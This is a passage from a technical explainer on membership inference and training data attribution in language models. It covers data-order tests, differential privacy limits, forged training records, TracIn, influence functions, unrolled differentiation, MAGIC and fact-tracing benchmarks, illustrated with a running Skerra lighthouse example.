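The test covered more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. The weakest results for Pythia came from small models whose fine-tuning had badly damaged their general performance. The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of one Pythia model. Its developers say they trained it on data without duplicates, but its probabilities matched the order of the data with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

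A variant uses only Bob's text, without access to his model. It counts how many short phrases in that text match each batch of Alice's data, and it needs at least several hundred thousand tokens. Another variant needs only a few hundred tokens, but Alice has to repeat the last part of her training several times with the data in a different order.

Because the order is random, Bob's model can be correlated with that order only through Alice's training. A significant result therefore shows that single sequences left lasting traces in the probabilities the model gives them, even after fine-tuning. It does not show which sequences left traces, and the average trace is tiny. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found training order in a model's activations, whereas this test finds it in the output. The newspaper from the beginning of this section could use this test only if the company disclosed the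 order of at least part of its training data.

### A limit on every test

The failure of one test leaves open whether a better one would succeed. Differential privacy can rule this out within stated limits. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

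Under differential privacy, including one example in the training data can make any result at most e^ε times as probable, apart from a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise to every training step.

If a model is trained with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, a membership test's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. When ε = 2 and δ is negligible, e^ε is about 7.4, so a test with a 1% false-positive rate can detect at most 7.4% of members, however much computing power it uses. Someone who starts with even odds can become at most 88% certain that an example was in the data.

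In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that it had pretrained entirely with differential privacy (ε ≤ 2, δ ≈ 10⁻¹⁰). Google reported that it performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Feldman's long-tail argument implies some loss of performance, because a model that cannot depend much on any one example cannot learn cases that appear only once.

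The guarantee for VaultGemma applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person or a fact. If a text appears in k sequences, the limit on their combined effect rises to about e^(kε), which is nearly 500 million for ten copies and ε = 2. A model like VaultGemma could therefore learn the date 1871 from 401 pages about the Skerra lighthouse, and the guarantee would still limit the effect of the one newsletter that gives 1874.

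### The same weights without the example

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022) concluded in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that an auditor cannot prove from a model's weights alone whether a developer trained on an example x or removed it. The auditor would have to check the training procedure. An SGD step depends on a batch only through its average gradient, so a batch without x leads to the same weights as a batch with x if their average gradients match. The researchers searched for replacement batches among other examples and found some that came close to reproducing the original steps. They called this forging.

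A developer accused of using someone's data could try to exploit this. Kong and colleagues (2023) showed how the developer might contest the result of a membership test by producing a training record that omits the disputed example.

However, *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) derived conditions under which no other batch can produce exactly the same weights. These conditions held for checkpoints that the earlier method, which required only a close match, would have classed as forgeable. The small errors in forged steps also grew as training continued, much as a tiny change to the weights did in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues. An auditor who can repeat the recorded steps precisely may therefore be able to detect a forged record.

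Even a perfect forgery would show only that the weights could have arisen without the example. LiRA compares how probable the model's behaviour is when the example is in the training data and when it isn't. A forgery barely changes those probabilities, because it relies on a carefully selected sequence of batches that almost no ordinary training run would follow.

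## How influence functions and related methods work

A developer has more to work with than a finished model's output, and could in principle keep a complete record of training, with the starting weights, every batch and every update. For plain SGD, the entries in this record add up exactly:

final weights = starting weights − Σ over steps t of (η_t / B) × (sum of the gradients of the examples in batch t)

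Leaving an example out of training removes its own gradients and changes all the later ones. Subtracting only the gradient updates from the newsletter that dates the Skerra lighthouse to 1874 would therefore not produce the model that would have existed without the newsletter.

The one-parameter rule θ ← θ + η(y − θ) shows how much this can matter. Let η be 0.01, let θ start at 0.5, and let the first example be a 1. Its entry in the record is +0.005, so deleting that entry lowers the final θ by 0.005. If the example is instead left out of training, θ is 0.005 lower at the second step, but each later 1 then pulls it up slightly more and each later 0 pulls it down slightly less. Each step closes 1% of the remaining gap between training with and without the example, so after 99 more steps the gap is only 0.0018. The record overstates the example's effect by a factor of 2.7.

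Training data attribution methods differ in how they handle an example's effect on later training steps. TracIn ignores this effect. Influence functions assume that training ended at a minimum, where the path taken to reach it no longer matters. More recent methods follow that path step by step.

### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, derived TracIn directly from the training record. Write g(z) for the gradient of the loss on example z. When a training step changes the weights slightly, the loss on some test example z′ changes by about g(z′) · (change in weights), where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The record gives the change in weights as a sum over the batch, so each example in the batch has its own term. Adding up the terms for one training example z gives its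 score:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σ over steps t whose batch contains z of (η_t / B) × g(z′) · g(z)

The score is positive if the steps that lowered the loss on z also tended to lower the loss on z′. Summed over all training examples, the scores approximate how much the loss on z′ fell during training. The approximation is accurate for single steps. Garima and colleagues compared the estimated and actual change in loss at individual steps for 100 MNIST test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

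Computing the score at every step would mean repeating the whole training run, so the practical version calculates η × g(z′) · g(z) at only a few checkpoints. The choice of checkpoints matters. In the example with 70 ones and 30 zeros, with half the squared error as the loss and a 1 as the test example, each training example of 1 scores 0.09 at θ = 0.7 and each 0 scores −0.21, before multiplying by η. The totals are 6.3 and −6.3, which cancel because the loss has stopped falling. A single checkpoint at the end therefore shows which way each example pushes θ at that point, but little about how θ reached 0.7. In the MNIST experiments, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last one did.

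Garima and colleagues tested TracIn by changing 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to plausible wrong ones and ranking the images by self-influence, which is each image's influence score for its own loss. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the changed labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and another method. Self-influence is useful for finding bad labels, but mislabelled images tend to have large gradients, and a method can detect those without being able to predict what retraining would do.

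Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that TracIn leaves out how one step affects the gradients at later steps. In the one-parameter example, TracIn counts the 0.005 but misses its decay to 0.0018.

Garima and colleagues, however, argue that the leave-one-out effect is the wrong measure when the data contain copies, and they were not trying to estimate it. TracIn attributes part of the model's shift towards 1871 to each of the 401 pages that give that date for the lighthouse, including the harbour master's blog.

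### Deriving the influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted the influence function, a technique from statistics, to machine learning. The method assumes that training found the weights θ* with the lowest average loss R(θ) over the n training examples, so it needs no record of how the weights changed during training.

The first step is to give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimize becomes R(θ) + ε × (loss on z). The parameters that minimize this quantity are written θ(ε). Example z already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so setting ε to −1/n removes it.

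At a minimum the gradient is zero, which gives the optimality condition

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε × g(z) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side does not change as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0, the derivative is

H × dθ/dε + g(z) = 0

where H is the Hessian of R at θ*. Solving for dθ/dε gives −H⁻¹ g(z), the inverse Hessian times the gradient. Moving from ε = 0 to ε = −1/n along this straight line then gives

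weights without z ≈ θ* + (1/n) × H⁻¹ g(z)

and the loss on a test example z′ changes by about (1/n) × g(z′) · H⁻¹ g(z).

The influence function formula contains the same two gradients as TracIn, but with the inverse Hessian between them. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the other training examples' resistance to the removal of one. Removing an example hardly moves the weights where the loss curves sharply, because moving them would raise the loss on many other examples, but it can move them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. When Koh and Liang left the inverse Hessian out of the calculation for a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7. When they included it, many of those images turned out to be harmful.

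### A check on 70 ones and 30 zeros

We can test the formula on the mean of 70 ones and 30 zeros. If the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient is θ − y. At θ* = 0.7, the gradient is 0.7 for a zero and −0.3 for a one. Removing a zero should therefore raise the mean by 0.7/100, or 0.0070.

| Removed | Exact new mean | Influence function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One zero | 70/99 = 0.7071 | 0.7070 |
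| One one | 69/99 = 0.6970 | 0.6970 |
| Ten zeros | 70/90 = 0.7778 | 0.7700 |
| All thirty zeros | 70/70 = 1.0000 | 0.9100 |

Using cross-entropy and a logit instead gives the same 0.0070 for one zero, because the curvature cancels when the change in the logit is converted back into a probability.

The formula is very accurate for one example but less accurate for groups. For all thirty zeros, it predicts a change of 0.21 when the true change is 0.30. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) reports the same tendency for real data, where adding up the scores of a coherent group usually underestimates the group's effect.

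All thirty zeros get a score of +0.0070 and all seventy ones get −0.0030. These scores are correct signed shares of the outcome, but even with better computation they couldn't identify one zero as the source of the model's uncertainty, because the zeros are interchangeable.

An influence function can identify training examples that have no substitutes. Koh and Liang removed all but four of the children from a training set of about 20,000 diabetic patients, then trained a classifier to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the classifier misclassified many children in the test data. For one of these errors, the four children had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients.

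### From small classifiers to networks

Calculating the Hessian directly is impossible for most networks, since a model with a million weights has a Hessian with 10¹² entries. However, a program can multiply the Hessian by a vector without writing out the matrix. Koh and Liang repeated such multiplications to approximate H⁻¹ g(z′) once for each test example, and then needed only a dot product with each training example's gradient.

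For an MNIST logistic regression model, whose loss has a single minimum, the predicted effects of removing training images closely matched the effects measured by retraining without them. For a convolutional network with only 2,616 weights, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.86. That figure covers only the 100 images with the largest predicted effects, and Koh and Liang continued training from the finished weights instead of retraining from scratch, which makes agreement more likely.

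Larger networks break several assumptions of the derivation:

- **A single minimum.** A network's loss usually has many minima, and retraining from the beginning may lead to a different one.
- **Finished training.** Developers usually stop before the gradient reaches zero, so the optimality condition does not hold.
- **An invertible Hessian with positive curvature.** In most directions a network's loss is almost flat, and in some it curves downwards.
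- **A small, proportional change.** The straight-line approximation has to hold all the way to ε = −1/n.

The usual remedy for the third problem is damping, which adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, but this can distort the result. In a network that Schioppa and colleagues examined, the most negative curvature was about −5. Cancelling it would take a λ above 5, which would shrink the estimated effect about 500-fold in a direction with a true curvature of 0.01. Many researchers therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related measure of curvature that is never negative for the usual losses and so needs much less damping.

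Schioppa and colleagues also proved that the classical formula can still apply when there is no single minimum. If the gradient is zero and the Hessian is invertible at the original weights, slightly reweighting an example creates a nearby point with the same properties, and the formula gives that point, although retraining might not end there.

### What the formula estimates in a network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

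1. The *warm-start gap* is the difference between retraining from the original starting weights and continuing from the finished ones. The formula describes a small move away from the finished weights, so it is closer to the second.
2. The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalizing the weights for moving away from where they were.
3. The *non-convergence gap* arises because the original training stopped early. Continuing without z then also changes the model simply by training it for longer.
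4. The *linearization error* comes from approximating a curved response by a straight line.
5. The *solver error* comes from calculating H⁻¹ g(z) only approximately.

In a wide range of networks, including a small language model, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new target that already includes the first three, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It consists of the weights that minimize

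(average change in the predictions on the training data) − (1/n) × (loss on z) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the finished weights)

The first term measures each change with a Bregman divergence, a kind of distance that depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, minimizing this term amounts to training the model on its own predictions. The PBRF describes how the finished model changes when it is made worse at z while its other predictions and its weights are kept nearly the same.

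Bae and colleagues compared the possible targets by deleting twenty random examples, one at a time, from part of MNIST. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence function's predictions and three measured changes in test loss.

| Network | Retrained from the start | Continued from the finished weights | PBRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
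| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With twenty deletions, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in magnitude to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none in the first column comes close. The correlations may be low partly because the true effect of one example is often smaller than the noise between runs. The last column shows that the calculation itself works fairly well for a different question.

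Bae and colleagues argue that answering this question is often good enough, for example for finding mislabelled data, and that including the effect of longer training makes the leave-one-out comparison less useful. Later work, including *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) and *Steering by Influence* (2026), has largely adopted their interpretation. *Steering by Influence* uses influence scores to choose how to adjust a model's activations.

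The argument is less convincing for someone who wants to know whether a particular page caused an answer. The PBRF starts from a model that training on the page may already have shaped, and describes how that model would respond to a change in the page's weight. The formula also scores any text with a gradient, whether or not it was in the training data, so a high score is no evidence that the model trained on the text. Garima and colleagues note that TracIn's checkpoint version can also score texts outside the training data.

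### Why predictions fade

Even when nothing in training is random, influence functions predict the effect of an example for only a limited number of steps. Schioppa and colleagues took a checkpoint, slightly reduced the weight of one training example, and continued training with the same batches as in an unchanged run. They repeated this for 32 training examples and measured the effects on 16 test examples. For BERT, an older language model that they fine-tuned to classify film reviews, the influence scores predicted the changes in loss well for the first few steps, but the correlation then quickly fell to around zero. For an image classifier, the correlation was never high, and it also declined.

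Small differences between two training runs can grow. In a direction with curvature h, each step with learning rate η multiplies an existing difference by 1 − ηh. In the one-parameter rule, h is 1, so differences shrink. If h is −5 and η is 0.01, a difference grows by 5% per step and is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper limit on the distance between the runs, and this limit grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. The distances they measured also grew exponentially. Once the runs are far apart, a straight-line approximation around the original weights no longer describes the difference.

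They conclude that influence functions can predict the result of a short period of fine-tuning but not of retraining. They applied this to correcting wrong answers. For each one, they found the 50 training examples that most strongly supported it, relabelled them with the answer they wanted, and fine-tuned for at most 50 steps. With BERT, this corrected errors much more reliably than using random examples with the same original label. With the image classifier, the success rate rose by only about 2%.

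### Approximations for large models

Calculating influence functions for a large language model requires an approximation of the curvature that takes much less computation and memory. A common choice is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates this with three million numbers. It uses two matrices with a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, and then corrects the scale in a million directions. The approximation ignores curvature that involves two layers at once, and treats a layer's inputs as unrelated to the gradients at its outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion weights.

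EK-FAC makes the inverse Hessian practical to compute approximately, but a separate gradient must still be computed for each candidate example. Scoring a whole pretraining dataset therefore takes roughly as much computation as another pass through it, unless a faster search first narrows down the candidates.

Storing the gradients for later questions is also impractical without compression. In a model with a billion weights, one gradient takes about 4 gigabytes, and a million of them take 4 petabytes. Random projection replaces each gradient with a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries. With 4,096 combinations per gradient, the million gradients fit into about 16 gigabytes. The projection approximately preserves dot products, with a typical error of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, when the gradients have length 1. An error of this size hardly affects a similarity of 0.5, but it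 can hide or reverse the order of thousands of examples whose similarities are all below 0.01. TRAK, a widely used method, combines random projection with averaging over several models or checkpoints, and has to compute the gradients again for each one.

Another common change is to divide each gradient by its length. Without this step, a few unusual examples with very large gradients can rank first for almost every question. But the scores then no longer estimate the effect of removal. In the example with 70 ones and 30 zeros, removing a zero changes the mean by about 0.0070 and removing a one changes it by about −0.0030, but the normalized scores differ only in sign.

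### Following the training path

Methods that follow the training path restore the term that TracIn leaves out. Let r_t be the estimated difference between the weights at step t without example z and with it. For SGD, the difference develops as

r_{t+1} = (I − η_t H_t) r_t + (η_t / B) × g(z) if z is in batch t

and the last term is absent if z is not in the batch. Here H_t is the Hessian for that batch, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The first part carries the existing difference forward, shrinking it in some directions and enlarging it in others. The second adds the direct effect of leaving z out at this step. The procedure is called unrolled differentiation, and for the one-parameter rule it gives the correct 0.0018.

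This forward calculation needs a separate list of numbers for every training example, with one number for each of the model's weights. The method can also run backwards from the loss on one test example. This scores all the training examples at once, but each test example needs its own backward run.

SOURCE, from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as statistically constant within each one, so it doesn't have to follow every step. A developer needs to save only a few checkpoints per segment. Data value embedding stores a compressed gradient for each example at the step where training used it, then works backwards through training once to add the effect of all later steps. This gives each example a list of numbers that can be compared with the gradient of any test example. Data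 value embedding needs much more storage than SOURCE, but it can score training examples against new test examples with little compute, and it can give one example different scores for different stages of training.

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. *GUILD* (2026), a study of imitation learning, explains that this can be done by saving the model after every step and working backwards. MAGIC instead uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which keeps a few saved states and recomputes the rest as needed. The number of saved states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so 10,000 steps need around a dozen. The developer must be able to repeat the run exactly, which means knowing the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. Each test example takes 3–5 times as much computation as training the model.

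### How well the best methods match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing many random sets of training examples, retraining each time, and calculating the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual loss on a test example. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's average correlation was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing methods, which included TRAK and EK-FAC. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, and the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, unlike the others'. Its accuracy fell as the share of examples removed grew towards 20%.

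Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated such tests with 300 retrained models for each share of training data removed. They also tried to reduce the computation needed. One backward run can measure a weighted combination of many test losses, so a few well-chosen runs may be enough to estimate the scores for all of them. The table shows the results of their best method for doing this on 500 test examples. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, they fine-tuned a model with 92 million weights.

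| Backward runs | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | TinyStories, 1% removed | TinyStories, 5% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Exact derivatives predict the results of retraining very well, but the correlations fall by about half when a fifth as many runs are shared across all the test examples.

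The high scores depend partly on the retrained models having the same starting weights and random choices as the original. MAGIC therefore predicted what this particular run would have produced, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. If the seed changes too, no method can predict the part of the result that comes from the seed. Estimating the average effect over seeds would require repeating the calculation for several training runs.

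Training also has to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures don't. Ilyas and Engstrom often solved this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, so the scores leave out the data from those steps. This fits the finding by Kwok and colleagues that networks are most sensitive to tiny changes early in training. For the language models, only the fine-tuning data was scored. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, that data was just 2,048 passages, so the near-perfect correlation is weak evidence about a single page in a pretraining dataset.

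Finally, removing 1% of CIFAR-10 means removing 500 images at once, so the test checks sums of 500 scores. A relatively small number of images with large effects can determine most of the variation in those sums. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that the large scores are accurate, but weaker evidence that the small ones are.

### From one model to a distribution

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the variation between seeds as part of what attribution should explain, instead of fixing the seed. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and removing an example changes that distribution. The example's influence is the resulting change in the distribution of some measured behaviour, such as the loss on a test example.

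The distributions of model outputs with and without a training example can differ in their mean, which earlier methods usually tried to estimate, but also in their variance. Suppose that every model trained without a certain page gives 1871 a probability of 0.6, while half of the models trained with it give 0.9 and the other half 0.3. The mean is 0.6 in both cases, so the page has no average effect, although it changes every model's probability by 0.3. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other, would detect this.

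Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a less extreme case when they fitted networks to points on a curve. Removing one point changed the mean prediction the most. Removing its neighbour had only a modest effect on the mean but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. To estimate such changes without retraining, they train several models, use unrolled differentiation to calculate how removing the data would have changed each one, and compare the two sets of results. On a small dataset about the strength of concrete, the distribution they predicted was closer to the results of retraining than the original distribution was.

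They also proved that, under certain assumptions, influence functions are the limit of unrolled differentiation over long training, even if the loss is not convex. The one-parameter rule shows how this can happen. Suppose θ is already close to 0.7, and let r be the difference due to leaving out one of the 30 zeros. That zero would come up once in 100 steps on average, and leaving it out adds η × 0.7 to r each time, or η × 0.007 per step. Each step also shrinks r by η × r. The two effects balance when r = 0.007, which is exactly the value the influence function gives. With η = 0.01, r reaches about 63% of this value after 100 steps. In a network, the gradient replaces 0.7 and the Hessian determines how fast r shrinks, so r settles at the inverse Hessian times the gradient, divided by n.

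This can be true even though Schioppa and colleagues found that influence functions become less accurate as training continues. Two individual runs may move far apart while the distribution of models changes only slightly. The theorem may therefore justify using influence functions to describe a distribution of training runs, but it doesn't show that they can predict a single run.

Bayesian influence functions, which researchers introduced in 2025, also start from a distribution but avoid the Hessian altogether. They assume that the probability of a set of weights is proportional to e^(−total training loss), which physicists call a Boltzmann distribution. Reducing the weight of example z in the total loss then changes the average of any quantity f at the rate

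Cov(f, loss on z)

the covariance between f and the loss on z. In other words, an example is influential if its loss rises and falls together with f as the weights vary. For 70 ones and 30 zeros, with half the squared error as the loss, θ has a normal distribution with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The loss on a zero is θ²/2, and its covariance with θ is 0.7 × 0.1², or 0.007. This again matches the influence function.

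For a real network, the covariance can be estimated by taking many small random steps around the finished weights and recording the losses. This method doesn't invert the Hessian, so it works even when the Hessian has no inverse. But the estimate depends on how far the steps can move from the finished weights, and it describes the neighbourhood of one finished model rather than all the models that training could have produced. Weak effects also require many samples. If the losses on a training example and a test example have a correlation of only 0.01, it takes about 10,000 independent samples to reduce the standard error to 0.01.

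## Checks of attribution methods on language models

Attribution scores have matched the results of retraining most closely on small datasets. Pretraining datasets are usually too large for retraining tests, so researchers have looked for other ways to check the scores. Many of these checks don't distinguish documents that state a fact from documents that caused the model to state it.

In the Skerra example, 401 pages state that the lighthouse opened in 1871. If the model already gave 1871 a probability of 0.99 when it trained on one of them, that page hardly affected the answer. A page about other lighthouses from 1871 may have made that answer more likely without mentioning Skerra. A search engine can find the pages that state the fact without using the model, but finding the pages that caused the answer requires evidence about how the model would have behaved without them.

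*TRAK* (2023), which introduced the random-projection method of that name, defines fact tracing as identifying the training examples that cause a language model to generate a fact. But the benchmark it uses measures whether a method retrieves texts that express the same fact.

### Word matching against gradients

That benchmark comes from Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. It consists of sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, labelled with the facts they express. Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned the language model mT5 on these sentences, hiding one name at a time for the model to fill in. They tested attribution only on facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The model must therefore have learned these facts from the fine-tuning data, though not necessarily from the sentences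 that state them.

They compared two attribution methods with a baseline, BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In a question about the Skerra lighthouse, "Skerra" would count for much more than "opened". BM25 uses no information about the model. One of the attribution methods was TracIn, and the other ranks training sentences by how similar the model's activations on them are to its activations on the question.

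Each score in the table is 100 times the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence. A method would score 100 if it always ranked a correct sentence first, and 25 if its first correct sentence always came fourth.

| Method | Real facts | Invented facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 77.6 | 87.7 |
| TracIn | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| Similarity of activations | 64.3 | 99.6 |

TracIn did worse than BM25 on real facts, even though the comparison favoured TracIn. It only had to rank a few hundred candidates, which always included the correct sentences, while BM25's score is for a search of the whole dataset. TracIn also did better with checkpoints from pretraining (62.4) than with checkpoints from fine-tuning, although the model learned these answers during fine-tuning.

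Akyürek and colleagues suspect that saturation explains much of this. mT5's pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, so the model may already have been close to many of the answers, leaving little change for TracIn to detect. The influence may also have been spread across so many similar sentences that each had only a weak signal.

The invented facts avoid both problems, because the model could not have learned them anywhere else. They concern entities with several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", which makes word matching harder. TracIn ranked a correct sentence first for every question. This experiment comes closer to testing cause, but each fact had 62 supporting examples on average and any of them counted as correct, so TracIn did not have to identify which ones had mattered.

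On real facts, dividing each gradient by its length raised TracIn's score by about 33 points with the pretraining checkpoints. TracIn also worked best with gradients from the embedding layer, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. These gradients depend heavily on which words a text contains, and that helps on a benchmark where correct sentences often share words with the question.

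### Scaling up to billions of weights

Before 2023, the largest models researchers had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million weights. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied them to far larger language models and found that influence was spread over many training sequences instead of concentrated in a few. The paper also checked its approximation and found it competitive with slower ways of calculating influence. This supports the calculation, but it does not show that retraining without the top-ranked sequences would change the model's answer.

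Two studies from 2025 looked at facts in pretraining data. Tyler Chang and colleagues introduced TrackStar, which compresses gradients and corrects them for how they correlate across the data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that TrackStar did worse than BM25 at retrieving texts that entail a fact. Laura Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and found documents supporting a given fact among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

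Ruis and colleagues also argued that models reason using procedural knowledge, meaning text that shows how to solve a type of problem. If so, a worked calculation with different numbers could influence a model's answer to a sum, and a search for the answer would miss it. For both facts and procedures, when a highly ranked text does not contain the answer, we can't tell from its content alone whether it is a real cause or a mistake by the attribution method.

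### Retraining before scoring

Sindlinger and colleagues addressed part of this problem by retraining before testing attribution. They chose a property that a model might learn, such as a grammatical pattern, and trained one model on all the data and a second on the data without the sentences that contain it. They tested attribution only on items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, where they had evidence that the removed sentences mattered as a group.

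The models followed the GPT-2 design and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For the grammatical tests, Sindlinger and colleagues used pairs of sentences of which only one is correct:

- *There* with a quantifier: "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Question word order: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?".
- Words such as *anymore* that need a negative: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
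- Reflexives: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".

The tests compared TrackStar, K-FAC (EK-FAC without its final correction) and a method that compares gradients without using curvature. Each method scored every sentence in a sample of 5 million training sentences by its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Precision in the top ten is the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that have the target property.

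Facts were tested with multiple-choice questions, and a fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. One model was trained on Common Corpus, a collection of freely licensed text, and another on Wikipedia. The table covers only facts whose two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, appeared together at least ten times in the training data. The grammatical results are for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and all figures are percentages.

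| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy without the supporting sentences | Best precision in the top ten | BM25 precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *There* with a quantifier | 98.1 | 91.3 | 86 | Lower |
| Question word order | 58.7 | 44.5 | At most 51 | About the same |
| *Anymore* and similar words | 86.0 | 54.0 | At most 51 | Lower |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 30 | 100 |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8 | 15.1 | 35 | Lower |
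| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | 26 | Lower |

K-FAC was the best of the three methods on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while comparing gradients without curvature was consistently the weakest.

The 86% for *there* is based on at most 87 of the 1,000 test pairs, because the model trained without the supporting sentences still got 91.3% of the pairs right. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some relevant sentences, and the pattern was also easy for the models to learn.

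BM25's perfect score on reflexives is little evidence of what caused the model's behavior. The two sentences in a pair differ only in the reflexive, so subtracting their scores cancels the shared words. BM25 then in effect searches for "himself", and every sentence it finds that way contains a reflexive. The same subtraction hurts BM25 on facts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so BM25 searches for "France" and ignores "Paris". When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 improved substantially on facts.

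The 30% score on reflexives may also understate how well the attribution methods work. K-FAC often selected sentences that lacked the pattern but were related to it. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" counts as a miss, but it links "boy" to a masculine pronoun and could help a model learn to choose "himself". However, when K-FAC did find sentences with a reflexive, fewer than 3% used a different reflexive from the test sentence. For *anymore* and similar words, about 30% of the hits used a different word.

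### Facts without their supporting sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both entities in a fact the full model had learned. If one of the entities had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that named it alone. This lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points for the model trained on Common Corpus and 3.2 for the one trained on Wikipedia.

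These net figures combine larger changes in both directions. Of the 601 Common Corpus facts, the full model had learned about 113 (18.8%), and the retrained model lost 52 of those. The net loss of 3.7 points is about 22 facts, so the retrained model must have gained about 30 that the full model had got wrong. On Wikipedia, it lost 261 of about 660 facts and gained about 160.

Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the loss of competing answers. For example, the model no longer ranked Warsaw above Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once sentences about Warsaw were removed. Chance probably contributed too, because the two models received their data in different orders and each dataset had only one such pair. If so, chance also accounts for some of the losses.

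Removing the supporting sentences left more than half of the learned facts intact. This is the study's best evidence for diffuse learning, in which a model arrives at a fact from many texts that do not state it. A model might give an answer that is common for that type of question, or infer from a Polish-sounding surname that a person was born in Poland. But the filter may have missed sentences that used unusual names for an entity, so some of these facts could still have had direct support.

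The top-ranked sentences fit the same picture, though less conclusively. For the Wikipedia model, this is what K-FAC placed in the top ten:

- 66% of the sentences named only one of the two entities.
- 19% named both.
- Most of the rest expressed the relation without either entity or with a different answer, such as "capital of" in a sentence about Germany.

Even 19% is far above chance. If 500 of the 5 million candidates named both entities, about one in a thousand random selections of ten would contain such a sentence, whereas K-FAC's ten contained about two on average. The large share of sentences with only one entity could reflect how the model learned or how the method scores text. About 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives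 a single name more weight in a very short text. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to retrain the model without the sentences that name only one entity.

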